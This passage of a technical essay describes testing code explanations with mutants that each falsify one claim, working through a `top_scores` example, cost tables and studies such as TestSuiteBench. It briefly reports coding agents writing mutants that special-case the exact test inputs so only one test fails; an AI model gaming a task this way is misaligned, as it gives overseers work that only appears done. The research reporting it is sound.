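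Becker and colleagues compared this method with three others. One treats the developer's change as a mutant and writes tests to distinguish it from the old code. The other two, ACH and an earlier tool, TestGen-LLM, use only the old code.

| Method | Uses the change | Changes with tests | Changes with a candidate catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and risks | yes | 617 | 49 (7.9%) |
| Change treated as a mutant | yes | 654 | 26 (4.0%) |
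| TestGen-LLM, with no need to cover new lines | no | 1,185 | 43 (3.6%) |
| ACH | no | 322 | 5 (1.6%) |

The gap between 7.9% and 1.6% exaggerates the value of listing risks, because ACH had no information about the change and its rate is based on five cases. The method with the 4.0% rate is a fairer comparison because it used the change. Inferring the intention and listing what could go wrong still roughly doubled that rate.

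A candidate catch is often a false alarm, because developers usually mean to change what the program does. The risk-based method produced candidate catches slightly more often for accepted changes than for rejected or abandoned ones. The researchers used hand-written rules and several language models to screen out likely false alarms, which cut human reviewers' work by about 70%.

They then contacted engineers about 41 candidate catches. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. One in five is a low success rate after so much screening, but a false alarm took an engineer a few minutes at most. The researchers described the new behaviour, for instance that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether the engineer expected it. The system ran only on changes that another tool had flagged as risky, so it might find fewer serious bugs in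 ordinary changes.

### Aiming mutants at an explanation

An evaluator could adapt the list of risks by asking a model how someone who relied on the explanation might misuse the program, rather than how a change might go wrong. The model could then write a mutant for each misuse. With `top_scores`, a programmer might assume that the function leaves the list unchanged or that it returns exactly `k` scores. The second assumption is false even of the original, which returns fewer if too few scores qualify, so listing these assumptions could also expose gaps in the explanation before anyone writes a mutant.

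Describing the target in words lets the evaluator concentrate on behaviour that matters to readers, which fixed operators can't do. But given the 36% relevance rating, a request for a certain kind of fault may produce something else, so each mutant needs checking against the request. A concern is also broader than a claim, so a mutant that fits the concern may falsify several claims or none.

ACH's use of execution carries over directly to testing explanations, since any test that kills a mutant also supplies a witness input. Testing explanations also avoids the hardest part of writing catching tests, which is finding out what the developer intended, because the original program defines correct behaviour.

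ACH has never scored an explanation, however, and two of its design choices would be mistakes in a system that did. One is that it keeps only the faults that existing tests miss. If any test of `top_scores` includes a score equal to `floor` that belongs in the result, ACH would discard the mutant with `>`, even though that mutant is an excellent test of claim 1. ACH discarded more than 22,000 of Meta's mutants at this stage, and those that ran but failed a test would still have been valid for testing explanations.

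The other is the request for a bug in every method. This suits ACH, which needs only one difference that a test can catch. But suppose a class has ten methods and its explanation describes one precisely and the other nine vaguely. A mutant with a bug in all ten could make the precise part false, and the explanation would get full credit for rejecting it. If ten mutants each had a bug in a different method, the explanation would reject only one.

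## Making a mutant that falsifies one claim

Testing the claim that `top_scores` keeps duplicates requires a claim-targeted mutant, a version that drops duplicates but leaves the other four claims true. Neither fixed operators nor a system like ACH reliably produces such mutants.

No published study appears to have tested code explanations with claim-targeted mutants. Khatib and colleagues come closest, with 624 comparisons of summaries across 62 programs, but they chose each mutation by its type and its place in the code, regardless of what the summary claimed. Researchers have already built most of the parts needed for other purposes, such as grading test suites. The procedure below combines those parts, and nobody has yet measured how well they work together.

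### The procedure

1. Split the explanation into claims.
2. Set aside the claims that running the program cannot settle, such as what the code is for or whether it is readable.
3. Check each remaining claim on the original program. If a claim is false there, record the error and build no mutant for it.
4. Choose a target claim and write down its negation as behaviour, with an example input and output.
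5. Ask the mutant writer for the smallest edit that brings this behaviour about.
6. Find a witness input on which the target claim is true of the original and false of the mutant.
7. Check the other claims on the mutant. If one of them is now false, go back to step 5.
8. Remove comments, names and file names that give the change away.
9. Run the probe. Either a judge decides whether an explanation fits the mutant, or the explainer describes the mutant afresh.

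In step 6, one input is enough to show that the target claim is false of the mutant. Step 7 needs many varied inputs to check that the other four claims are true of it, and even those inputs can't prove that they are.

### Getting claims out of prose

The explanation of `top_scores` used so far is already a list of claims. Real explanations look more like this: "A fast helper for the leaderboard that returns up to `k` of the best scores, ties included." Step 2 sets aside "for the leaderboard", which no run can confirm, and "fast", unless the writer meant something measurable by it. "Up to `k`" is claim 3. "Ties included" is harder because it could mean that two equal scores both count (claim 4) or that a score equal to `floor` counts (claim 1). If the splitter, the person or model that extracts the claims, picks the wrong reading, the mutant will test a claim that isn't in the explanation.

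Splitters also leave claims out. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, asked an agent to explain 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. They ran the agent five times on each bug and judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. A model then rewrote each explanation as formal facts, such as that a variable had no value at a certain line or that its value reached another line, and a logic program checked whether the facts implied the bug. With one rewriting pass, the check confirmed only 18 of the 88 valid explanations, mainly because the model had left out facts that were in the text. Pooling the facts from five passes raised this to 36. The model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and current models would probably omit fewer facts. Pooling several passes still takes little compute and reduces omissions, though with ordinary prose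 it can also collect more misreadings.

In a second experiment, the agent had to decide whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It was wrong on 8 of 20 questions, and the formal check caught 6 of those errors. The check also rejected three correct answers, because its vocabulary of facts was too coarse to show, for example, that a `switch` statement matched a chain of `if` statements. In both experiments, Sistla and colleagues tested whether an agent's claims supported its conclusion. They left testing whether the claims were true of the code to future work. Step 3 does this by running the code.

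If an evaluator skips the splitter and has the explainer supply a list of claims along with its prose, the list may contradict the prose. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to produce both a prose explanation of a program and separate tags for properties such as its running time. Given a selection sort, a model produced correct tags, including a running time that grows with the square of the list's length, but its prose began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." The prose gave the right running time in only about 18% of the examples they reviewed, whereas guessing among the three options would give 33%.

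The training included an extra objective that rewarded the model when a simple classifier could read the correct properties from its internal state as it processed the explanation. The classifier succeeded 98.6% of the time, but the prose still described other algorithms. Giving this objective up to 10,000 times as much weight changed nothing, because it acted on the internal state and not on the words. Much of the mismatch came from the training data, which deliberately paired programs with explanations of other programs, so we can't infer how often a current explainer would contradict its own list. Still, the result shows that a correct list is no evidence that the prose beside it is correct, so the claims should come from the text that people will read.

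One way to check a splitter's work is to translate it back. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a formal specification matches a requirement written in English. One model describes the specification in English without seeing the requirement, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to see sorting in the specification even when it isn't there. A second model then compares the two English texts. This method raised average accuracy on matching and mismatching pairs by 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the formal language, compared with a single model that had the same guidance but saw both the requirement and the specification. When the second model also saw the specification, the benefit nearly vanished with the strongest judge.

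Applying the method to claim 2 could expose the weak condition described earlier. The code `result == sorted(result, reverse=True)` translates back as "the returned scores are in descending order". Comparing this with the claim that the highest scores come first shows that the condition can hold even when the highest scores are missing.

### Checking the claims on the original

*PROGRESS* (2026) includes a step much like step 3. Its system derives properties from a method's intended behaviour and runs them on the unmutated program before making any mutants. Of 880 properties, 816 held, and the system discarded the 64 that failed as false alarms. Discarding them makes sense when the aim is to find planted bugs.

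An evaluator of explanations should look at the failures first. Each failure means that the splitter misread the text, the condition is wrong, or the explanation is wrong about the program. The last is the most serious fault an explanation can have, and the evaluator has found it without a mutant.

A mutant writer cannot falsify a claim that is already false of the original program. Suppose an explanation of `top_scores` contains the claim "drops scores equal to `floor`", but the original keeps them. If the mutant writer tried to reverse the claim by changing the comparison to `>`, the claim would be true of the mutant.

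### Claim 4: dropping duplicates

The negation of claim 4 is that when a qualifying score occurs twice, only one copy counts. One small edit does this by collecting the scores in a set, which holds each value once:

```python
kept = list({s for s in scores if s >= floor})
```

With `scores = [70, 90, 70, 50]`, `floor = 70` and `k = 2`, the mutant looks equivalent. The original keeps three scores and returns the top two, `[90, 70]`. The mutant keeps only 90 and 70, so it returns the same list. With `k = 3`, the original returns `[90, 70, 70]` and the mutant still returns `[90, 70]`. The outputs differ only when `k` is large enough to include the second 70.

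The earlier set of executable conditions had none for claim 4, because the cut at `k` can remove duplicates legitimately. A condition can avoid that problem by judging only results that are shorter than `k`, where the cut removed nothing:

```python
len(result) >= k or all(result.count(s) == before.count(s) for s in result)
```

`before` is a copy of the caller's list. With `k = 3`, the original satisfies the condition because its result has three scores. The mutant fails it because its result has only two scores and contains 70 once, while `before` contains 70 twice.

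An input can separate the two programs without violating this condition. With `scores = [70, 90, 90, 50]` and `k = 2`, the original returns `[90, 90]` and the mutant returns `[90, 70]`. Both results are full, so the condition is true of both. Step 6 therefore asks for more than a difference in output. The rule comes from Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, who test programs against stated safety properties. Write φ for the property, P for the original and p for the mutant. A test t kills p with respect to φ only if:

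> φ holds when t runs on P, and φ fails when t runs on p

They compared this rule with ordinary mutation testing on a model of a car's automatic transmission. The property required the car to stay at or below 120 mph and the engine at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute. Of 60 mutants, 47 were not equivalent to the original. In a set of 30 varied random tests, all 47 produced different output from the original, which would normally count as a perfect score, but only 25 violated the property. On a model of an aircraft's elevator controls, the corresponding tests distinguished 74 of 83 non-equivalent mutants from the original, but only 39 violated the property.

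The other mutants could violate the properties too. A search for inputs that cause violations found one for all 47 mutants in the first model and all 83 in the second. The search used the location of each change, which an evaluator who built the mutant knows but a tester looking for an unknown bug does not. If the evaluator's first few inputs cause no violation, that is a reason to search harder before discarding the mutant.

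### Claim 5: sorting the caller's list

The negation of claim 5 is that the call changes the caller's list. The smallest edit that makes this true is the name swap mentioned earlier, which turns `kept.sort` into `scores.sort`. The swap also makes claim 2 false, so the mutant fails step 7.

Sorting the caller's list before the filter, as in the mutant shown for ACH, solves the problem. The mutant then returns the same value as the original for any list of ordinary numbers. The only difference is that it changes the caller's list from `[70, 90, 70, 50]` to `[90, 70, 70, 50]`, while the original leaves the list unchanged.

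In earlier examples, a test missed the fault because its input never reached the changed code, made no difference there, or led to a difference that the cut at `k` then hid. Bartocci and colleagues describe a fourth case, in which the difference is observable but the test does not check for it. For example, a test misses the sorting mutant if it does not check the caller's list.

The evaluator can still miss the difference in at least two ways. A list already in descending order does not change when the mutant sorts it, and people often write test data in sorted order. The evaluator might also pass the same list object to both programs instead of giving each its own copy, and would then be comparing the list with itself.

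An input of the wrong type can cause the opposite problem. If the caller passes a tuple, a fixed sequence that Python cannot sort in place, the original works but the mutant crashes, and every claim about the result would seem to fail. Claim 5 is about a list, so the inputs in step 7 should be lists.

### The claim-by-mutant table

Once each claim has a mutant, a table can show whether each mutant falsifies its target claim and no others. The table below uses `scores = [70, 90, 70, 50]` and `floor = 70`. A claim is marked false if it fails for either value of `k`.

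| Program | Result, `k = 2` | Result, `k = 3` | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `[90, 70]` | `[90, 70, 70]` | true | true | true | true | true |
| `>=` becomes `>` | `[90]` | `[90]` | **false** | true | true | true | true |
| `reverse=True` removed | `[70, 70]` | `[70, 70, 90]` | true | **false** | true | true | true |
| `[:k]` becomes `[:k+1]` | `[90, 70, 70]` | `[90, 70, 70]` | true | true | **false** | true | true |
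| Scores collected in a set | `[90, 70]` | `[90, 70]` | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| Caller's list sorted first | `[90, 70]` | `[90, 70, 70]` | true | true | true | true | **false** |

In a clean set of mutants, each row below the original has exactly one "false". If a column has no "false", no mutant tests that claim. No single value of `k` is enough to detect all five mutants here, because the one with `[:k+1]` can be detected only at `k = 2` and the one with the set only at `k = 3`.

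In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a much larger scale, using tests in place of the claims in this table. They needed mutants that each violated one requirement to measure how well coding agents write test suites from a specification. They used 165 command-line applications, each with a detailed specification and a large set of reference tests. For each section of a specification, they picked six tests, preferring those that few other sections shared. For each test, a coding agent then edited the program so that the test would fail and, ideally, every other test would still pass.

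The first attempts were often too broad, and only 32.4% of the mutants failed exactly one test. The researchers kept the best three of every six and had an agent narrow them. They then dropped any mutant that passed its chosen test or failed more than 20% of the unrelated ones. In the final set of 12,130 mutants, 73.0% failed exactly one test, and the average share of unrelated tests that a mutant failed had fallen from 1.45% to 0.17%.

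Based on those figures, a coding agent seems able to carry out steps 5 to 7 on real programs if it gets a second attempt and someone discards the failures. More than a quarter of the final mutants still failed more than one test, but they may not have broken more than one requirement, because several tests may check the same one.

### Claims that fall together

Sometimes no edit can make one claim false without also making another false. An earlier section suggested rewording claim 1 as "keeps every score at or above `floor` and no others", because the original wording allowed some obviously wrong programs. With the new wording, a program that drops the second 70 fails to keep every score at or above `floor`, so the set mutant makes both claim 1 and claim 4 false.

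The reworded claim 1 implies claim 4, so any program that violates claim 4 also violates claim 1. A program can violate one claim and satisfy all the others exactly when the others do not together imply that claim. A claim that the others do imply adds no information to the explanation, but it may still be worth including because a reader might not notice that "every score" covers duplicates.

The evaluator can treat the two claims as one target or reword them so that they overlap less. Claim 1 could become "a score qualifies if and only if it is at or above `floor`", and claim 4 could become "if a qualifying score occurs twice, both copies count". The set mutant then violates only claim 4.

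In other cases two claims are logically independent but depend on the same line of code, so the smallest edit breaks both. That happened with the first attempt at claim 5, and a slightly larger edit separated the claims. Egashira and colleagues required an agent to leave a mutant as it was and record why if the agent could narrow it further only by detecting the test environment or breaking another of their rules.

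### Special cases disguised as broken rules

The request for a small edit with one effect has a cheap solution that is useless for testing an explanation:

```python
if scores == [70, 90, 70, 50] and k == 3:
    return [90, 70]
```

This code, placed at the top of `top_scores`, makes claim 4 false on the witness input and changes nothing else. It passes steps 6 and 7, but the program still keeps duplicates in every other list. Anyone who read the code would also notice the odd special case.

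Agents do write mutants that fail only for the exact inputs in a test. One application in *TestSuiteBench* manages lists of domain names, and one of its tests added three domains, `site1.test`, `site2.test` and `site3.test`. An agent that had not been told to avoid this wrote a mutant that failed only for those three names. When the researchers told it to change the logic behind the behaviour, it wrote a mutant that dropped all but the first of three domains, whatever their names. Both mutants failed only the chosen test, so counting failed tests could not distinguish them.

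A second witness input with different values can distinguish the set mutant from the version with the special case. With `scores = [60, 80, 60, 40]`, `floor = 60` and `k = 3`, the set mutant returns `[80, 60]`, while the original and the version with the special case both return `[80, 60, 60]`.

### Changing the description instead of the code

Intent-based mutation starts by altering a program's description instead of its code. Hamidi and colleagues hide one word of the English description and have BERT, an older language model, fill the gap. GPT-3.5 then writes a new program from the altered description. They obtained 2,357 programs from the descriptions of 29 short Java exercises, and 2,144 of them compiled.

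The intent-based mutants behaved differently from those of μBERT, which changes one token of the code at a time. Hamidi and colleagues report that μBERT's mutants did not subsume 55% of the intent-based ones. One mutant subsumes another if every test that kills the first also kills the second, so a mutant that no other subsumes can reveal a gap in the tests that the others would miss. The comparison was only with μBERT, which relies on a small language model, so the result is weak evidence about tools with fixed operators.

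For testing claims, the method's weakness is that a small change in the description can produce a large change in the program. On average, the new programs differed from the original by about 69 distinct tokens, compared with 1.3 for μBERT. One exercise sorts the values at the even positions of a list and leaves the odd positions alone, so it turns `[5, 6, 3, 4]` into `[3, 6, 5, 4]`. Replacing one "even" with "odd" led GPT-3.5 to write a program that, as printed in the paper, returns `[5, 3, 4, 6]`. This program puts the values from the even positions first, followed by the sorted values from the odd positions, so both halves of the description are false of it.

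(The paper's own account of this mutant is that it does the exact opposite of the original, sorting the odd positions and keeping the even ones. The printed code does not do that. It is easy to describe what such code seems meant to do.)

In another case, BERT changed a single digit in a worked example. The rule stayed the same, but the program generated from the altered description wrote the sorted values into the odd positions. GPT-3.5 also produced faulty programs from unaltered descriptions, so its own mistakes probably caused some of the differences. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but it would still be working without the original code, so the rest of the program could change too. Steps 4 and 5 keep the useful part of the idea, a change stated in English, and apply it to the existing program.

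### Removing cues

Each mutant in *TestSuiteBench* has a comment containing the word "MUTATED" at the point of the change and is stored in a directory named after its identifier. These labels are harmless when a test suite runs the compiled program. Comments and file names such as `claim4_mutant.py` need the treatment described in the previous section before a judge or an explainer reads the code. Amster and colleagues had a similar problem in early runs, where the name of a test item could reveal how they had built it.

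Some cues remain in the code itself. A set in the middle of a list-processing function may look like a late addition, and a judge could learn to object to anything that looks edited. To counter this, Amster and colleagues included control items, in which they rewrote a specification without changing its meaning. A judge that objected to every edited item would get all of these controls wrong, and they made up 1,029 of the 1,854 items for which the correct answer was "match".

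A probe of `top_scores` could include a version that builds `kept` with a loop, or one that replaces the sort with `kept = sorted(kept, reverse=True)`. All five claims are true of both versions. Amster and colleagues could prove that some of their controls kept the same meaning. With ordinary Python, an evaluator usually has to rely on simple rewrites and a good set of tests.

### Reading the result

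When a mutant correctly targets one of an explanation's claims, the explanation is false of that mutant. The explanation's rejection rate on such mutants is therefore always 1, however good or bad the explanation is. Each of the five mutants in the table targets a different one of the five claims, so the five-claim explanation was certain to score 5 out of 5 on them.

The known answer is useful for checking the judge. A judge may accept an ordinary mutant because the explanation is too vague to rule it out, but a mutant made to falsify a specific claim removes that possibility. If steps 1 to 7 went well, a judge that reads "keeps duplicates" and accepts the set mutant is wrong.

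The same applies to a model that writes tests from the explanation, and its errors may be common. In *TestSuiteBench*, the test suites of the best agent, Claude Opus 5, killed only 55.5% of the mutants, although the specifications covered every behaviour that the mutants broke. Programs that the same agent wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests, so it had understood the text. The tests often missed the necessary combination of inputs. For example, one specification described a search command that accepts several files, and a mutant ignored the second file. A weaker agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed the mutant because it tested the command with only one file. These agents had to test a whole application. An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking for tests of one named claim at a time.

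To learn something about an explanation, the evaluator has to use mutants that target someone else's claims about the same program. "Returns the best scores" got only 0.2 earlier because it was tested on mutants of this kind.

The best evidence that this works comes from tests of web services. *RESTestBench* (Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 requirements for three services and 228 mutants written by hand, each violating one requirement. One mutant returns the right email addresses but attaches them to the wrong users. Ten language models wrote tests from a precise and a vague version of each requirement. The tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the precise versions killed 92% of the mutants. With the vague versions, the strongest models killed only 49 to 54%, and most models' scores fell by 26 to 40 percentage points.

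The mutants were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the wording. But the precise versions also listed the steps for setting up a test and the exact values to check, so some of the gain must have come from making the test easier to write, as well as from ruling out more wrong behaviour.

Kogler and colleagues made their mutants by hand, partly because they knew of no automatic tool that could produce mutants relevant to a requirement written in English. Egashira and colleagues, who published six months later, used coding agents to make theirs.

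Asking the explainer to explain the mutant afresh avoids the problem of the guaranteed score. If the explainer claims that the original keeps duplicates and says the same of the set mutant, it has made a definite error about a known behaviour. Khatib and colleagues had to judge whether any change was visible between two summaries. With a claim-targeted mutant, the evaluator can check whether one particular statement has gone.

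### What the explanation leaves out

Every target in this procedure comes from the explanation, so the procedure cannot find a behaviour that the explanation omits. This version of `top_scores` has no filter at all:

```python
def top_scores(scores, k, floor):
    kept = list(scores)
    kept.sort(reverse=True)
    return kept[:k]
```

With the usual list, `floor = 70` and `k = 4`, the mutant returns `[90, 70, 70, 50]`, whereas the original returns `[90, 70, 70]`. The `floor` argument no longer has any effect, yet all five claims are true of the mutant. It keeps scores equal to `floor`, because it doesn't filter out any scores. It also puts the highest first, returns at most `k`, keeps duplicates and doesn't modify the caller's list.

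Amster and colleagues give a similar example from formal verification. A specification for sorting may require only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification does not require the output to contain the same items as the input.

*TestSuiteBench* also samples only some requirements and doesn't penalize gaps in a test suite's coverage of the others. This does less harm than it would in a test of an explanation, because the targets come from a full specification and the agents cannot know which parts the researchers chose. In a test of an explanation, the targets come from the explanation itself, so an explainer that left out claim 5 would never be tested with the mutant that sorts the caller's list.

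No claim in the list concerns scores below `floor`, so splitting the text more carefully or adding more mutants per claim would not help. A second explanation might include the missing claim, such as "drops scores below `floor`", or a fixed operator might expose the gap, as the swap of `>=` for `<=` did earlier.

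## Choosing a mix for coverage, realism and cost

None of the five mutants in the claim-by-mutant table reveals that the explanation omits what happens to scores below `floor`. The mutants change all three lines of `top_scores`, and each makes a different claim false, so anyone counting lines or claims would still call the set complete.

### Three kinds of coverage

An evaluator needs to keep track of three things:

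- Places: which parts of the code at least one mutant changes.
- Claims: which statements in the explanation at least one mutant makes false.
- Kinds of fault: the ways in which the mutants go wrong, such as a shifted boundary, a missing step, the wrong variable or an unwanted side effect.

Fixed operators are best for covering locations in the code, because a tool visits every site, whether or not anyone thinks it matters. Claim-targeted mutants cover the explanation's claims. Model-written mutants include the widest range of faults but can underrepresent some kinds. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, 15.3% of Major's mutants deleted code, against 2.1% of LLMut's with GPT-4o, so a set from LLMut alone would contain few missing steps, such as a deleted sort.

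Finding omissions in an explanation requires untargeted mutants, such as the swap of `>=` for `<=` that exposed the missing claim about low scores. The tester first changes the program, then checks whether the explanation covers the change.

Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 such omissions, in which postconditions written by GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 were true of a method but failed to rule out a mutant. In 39 cases the postconditions were too loose about the return value, and in 8 they didn't constrain the state of an object. In the other 3, the postcondition crashed on the mutant's output.

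One of the methods calculates the distance between two points. Claude's conditions required the result to be non-negative, and to be zero exactly when the points are the same. A mutant starts the sum of squares at 1 instead of 0, so it puts (0, 0) and (3, 4) about 5.1 apart instead of 5. Both conditions still hold for any two different points. Someone aiming mutants at those two conditions would have had no reason to try this change.

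The same study gives the best evidence for mixing sources. Some of its mutants came from the operators of mutmut and PIT, and the rest came from GPT-4o mini, which filled in masked lines. Zhang and Zhai took the sets of postconditions that ruled out every mutant from one source and tested them on the mutants from the other. The table gives the share of these sets that failed the second test, for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5.

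| Source that the postconditions had passed | Failed the other source, Python | Failed the other source, Java |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operators | 13–21% | 11–25% |
| Language model | 15–21% | 4–6% |

In Java, the model-written mutants left less for the other source to find. In Python, neither source could replace the other.

Variety seems to matter more than numbers. When Zhang and Zhai randomly removed half of the model-written mutants, the share of Claude's sets that counted as complete rose only from 20.7% to 21.6%. When they removed all of them, it rose to 29.4%. (Those totals imply that about 30% of the sets that passed the fixed operators failed the model-written mutants, which is above the range in the table, so the figures are best read as approximate.)

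### Should the faults be realistic?

People misread explanations in predictable ways. They confuse "above" with "at or above", or assume that a function that returns a sorted list also sorts the original list. A realistic mutant behaves the way such a reader wrongly expects. If the explanation is true of both the code and the mutant, a reader could easily think the code behaves like the mutant. Hardly anyone would think that `top_scores` always returns `None`, so a mutant that does so tests very little.

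Realistic mutants are also easier to interpret when an explanation fails to reject them. If a programmer could plausibly make the mistake, the explanation should probably include the missing detail. Real bugs would be even more realistic, but Zhang and Zhai chose not to use them because a fixed method usually has only one buggy version, which is too few to measure completeness.

However, a probe only needs to change behaviour in a definite way, even if programmers are unlikely to make that mistake. Few programmers would write `<=` in `top_scores` without noticing, but that mutant still exposed a real gap.

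Realistic faults can also make a test of an explainer too easy, because a model may recognise a familiar bug without following the code. Khatib and colleagues changed a merge sort so that it divided the list at a third of its length instead of half. GPT-4's summary called this a mistake and gave the usual code, which counted as a success. But the usual code appears in many textbooks, and a model could notice the difference without working out its effect. In a standard merge sort, the change makes the function split a list of two into an empty list and the same list of two, then call itself on that list repeatedly until Python stops it. GPT-5.2 called changes mistakes in almost half of its successes, so recognition may account for some of those as well.

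An explainer can also succeed by restating the code. In another mutant, the merge sort checked for more than two elements instead of more than one, and GPT-4's summary mentioned an initial check for more than two elements. This is correct, but the reader still has to work out that lists of two come back unsorted. Asking the explainer what the function returns for `[2, 1]` would show whether it can predict this result.

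How realistic a mutant should be therefore depends on who reads it. If the evaluator only runs tests or conditions on it, no reader can recognise the fault, so realistic faults are a good choice. If an explainer or a model judge reads the code, the best mutants look deliberate. The mutant with `>` looks deliberate, since a league might well require players to beat a threshold. The one without `reverse=True` doesn't, because it returns the lowest scores from a function called `top_scores`. Renaming the function `select_scores` in both versions would remove that clue.

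### The usable share

The usable share of a tool's raw mutants is what remains after removing duplicates, equivalent mutants and those that don't compile. Wang and colleagues count only duplicates that compile, so their rates combine like this:

> usable share = (compilable rate − duplicate rate) × (1 − equivalent rate)

For Major and for LLMut with GPT-4o, this gives:

> Major: (0.976 − 0) × (1 − 0.021) ≈ 0.96
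>
> LLMut: (0.764 − 0.078) × (1 − 0.031) ≈ 0.66

An evaluator who wants 100 usable mutants needs to generate about 105 with Major or 150 with LLMut. Most of LLMut's unusable mutants don't compile. Its rate of equivalent mutants is uncertain, but doubling that rate would lower the usable share only to 0.64.

The formula overcounts slightly because it includes mutants that compile but crash on every input. For claim-targeted mutants, it needs another factor, the share that falsify only the chosen claim. In *TestSuiteBench*, only about a third of first attempts failed exactly one test, so this factor could easily be the smallest of the three.

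### When judging costs more than generation

The evaluator has to generate and run every raw mutant, including those that turn out to be useless. Only the usable ones need a verdict, and some methods also require a fresh explanation of each. So:

> cost per usable mutant = (generation + running) ÷ usable share + re-explaining + judging

Suppose a fixed-operator mutant costs almost nothing to generate, a model-written one costs 1 cent, and running either costs 0.1 cents. Given the usable shares above, a usable mutant costs about 0.1 cents from fixed operators and 1.7 cents from a model, excluding the cost of judging it. Suppose also that 20% of usable fixed-operator mutants and 40% of usable model-written ones are informative, meaning they reveal something about the explanation that the other mutants don't. These prices and percentages are invented for illustration. The table shows what $50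 would buy.

| How the evaluator reaches a verdict | Added cost per mutant | Fixed operators: judged (informative) | Language model: judged (informative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved tests | 0.1 cents | 25,000 (5,000) | 2,800 (1,100) |
| Fresh explanation, model judge | 2 cents | 2,400 (480) | 1,350 (540) |
| Fresh explanation, human judge | $1.01 | 49 (10) | 48 (19) |

Fixed operators are much better value with saved tests, where generation is the main expense for model-written mutants. With a human judge, generation hardly affects the total cost, so the source with more informative mutants is much better value. The two sources are equally good value when re-explaining and judging together cost about 1.5 cents.

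The result depends on the assumption that model-written mutants are twice as likely to be informative. If they were 1.3 times as likely, which is the ratio between the coupling rates of LLMut and Major, the break-even point would rise to about 5 cents, still far below the cost of a person's time. If both kinds were equally likely to be informative, fixed operators would be cheaper in every row.

Human judging takes much longer than generation. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two researchers each spent about 13 hours checking 577 mutants for equivalence, or about 80 seconds per mutant, while GPT-4o took 1.3 seconds to write one. Yield can matter more than speed even without human judges. In tests by Kiele and colleagues, mutmut was faster per mutant but slower per verified fault.

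Grouping mutants before judging them also saves money. Changing `reverse=True` to `reverse=False` and deleting `reverse=True` produce different text but the same behaviour, so one verdict is enough for both. Mutants that give the same results on every saved input are good candidates for grouping, though their results could still differ on another input.

### Cheap mutants first

Another way to save money is to start with fixed operators and use a model only where they fall short. An appendix to *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach. The paper's framework, COINS, covers the 164 exercises in HumanEval and tests specifications written for Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs.

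For each exercise, COINS makes up to five mutants with simple operators. It uses a language model only when necessary, to make subtler changes such as swapping variables. It then runs the mutants and saves inputs with the wrong outputs that result. This gives ten negative cases per exercise, or 1,640 in all.

A specification that accepts one of these wrong outputs is too permissive. For example, one exercise sorts the values at every third position of a list, starting with the first, and leaves the rest alone. A specification might require only that those values be in increasing order and that the others stay the same. For the input `[2, 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10]`, it would accept the output `[0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0]`, because it doesn't require the sorted values to come from the original list. Like a vague explanation, this specification is true of the correct program but also of programs that do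 something else.

To pass, a specification first had to accept the correct outputs, about 756 per exercise, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview writing a formal proof for each. It then failed if it provably accepted any negative case. Six models scored from 1.22% (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 28.05% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview). These scores don't reliably show how many specifications were precise, because many failed due to invalid syntax or a missing proof. Only 30.49% of the specifications written by human experts passed the proofs for the correct outputs.

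The negative cases didn't change any of the six models' scores, because every specification that passed the positive cases also passed the negative ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to varied positive cases and simple exercises, which leave little room for a permissive specification. The procedure was also lenient, because a specification failed only if Gemini judged that it accepted a wrong output and then proved it. On the real methods in Zhang and Zhai's study, by contrast, mutants ruled out more than half of the correct sets for most models.

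Reaching a quota of ten cases is also weak evidence that fixed operators are enough. The operators listed for COINS would make only two mutants of `top_scores`, one with `<` in place of `>=` and one with `reverse=False`. With varied inputs, those two could supply all ten wrong outputs, but none would come from a fault in handling duplicates or the limit `k`. Cases that save only the return value would also miss a change to the caller's list. It would be better to use a language model whenever a claim or a kind of fault still has no mutant, however many cases the fixed operators have supplied.

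### A selection procedure for three cases

A quick regression check runs whenever the code, the explanation or the explainer changes. Its purpose is to notice a drop in quality, so it should be cheap and repeatable:

1. Pick one fixed-operator mutant per function, varying the operator from function to function.
2. Add any mutant that exposed a problem in the past.
3. Save a witness input for each, and update the set when the code changes.
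4. Check that the explanation is true of the original, then run the saved tests or conditions on the mutants.
5. Investigate only the verdicts that have changed.

About 100 random mutants from a codebase are enough to estimate a rejection rate to within 10 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, which Wang and colleagues also used. Using the same mutants each time makes smaller changes detectable. A small set can also be enough to compare explainers. When Zhang and Zhai kept a random tenth of their mutants, the five models stayed in the same order, although GPT-5's score rose from 25.5% to 33.1%. Their score rises because a set of postconditions has to rule out every mutant, which is easier when there are fewer. A rejection rate is an average, so a smaller random sample makes it noisier but doesn't bias it upward.

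An audit of one important explanation, such as the documentation of a payment function, justifies using all three sources and a person's time:

1. Make a claim-targeted mutant for each claim, and use these to check the judge.
2. Apply every fixed operator at every site, and group the mutants that behave alike.
3. Ask a model for faults that would harm someone who relied on the explanation, naming any kinds of fault that are still missing.
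4. Have a person read each mutant that the explanation fails to reject, and decide whether the cause is a serious omission, a reasonable simplification or a mistake by the judge.
5. Correct the explanation and repeat until only reasonable simplifications remain.

The result should include a list of problems as well as a rate. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a specification for a method that swaps the case of a letter. The specification passed formal verification, but it allowed a lowercase letter to become any capital letter and excluded valid inputs such as `+`. Fixing it requires a stricter condition on the output and a looser one on the input, which a single completeness score wouldn't reveal.

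A training signal has to cover many programs, and the same mutants may score thousands of explanations:

1. Make the mutants once, starting with fixed operators, and have a model fill the gaps in claims and kinds of fault.
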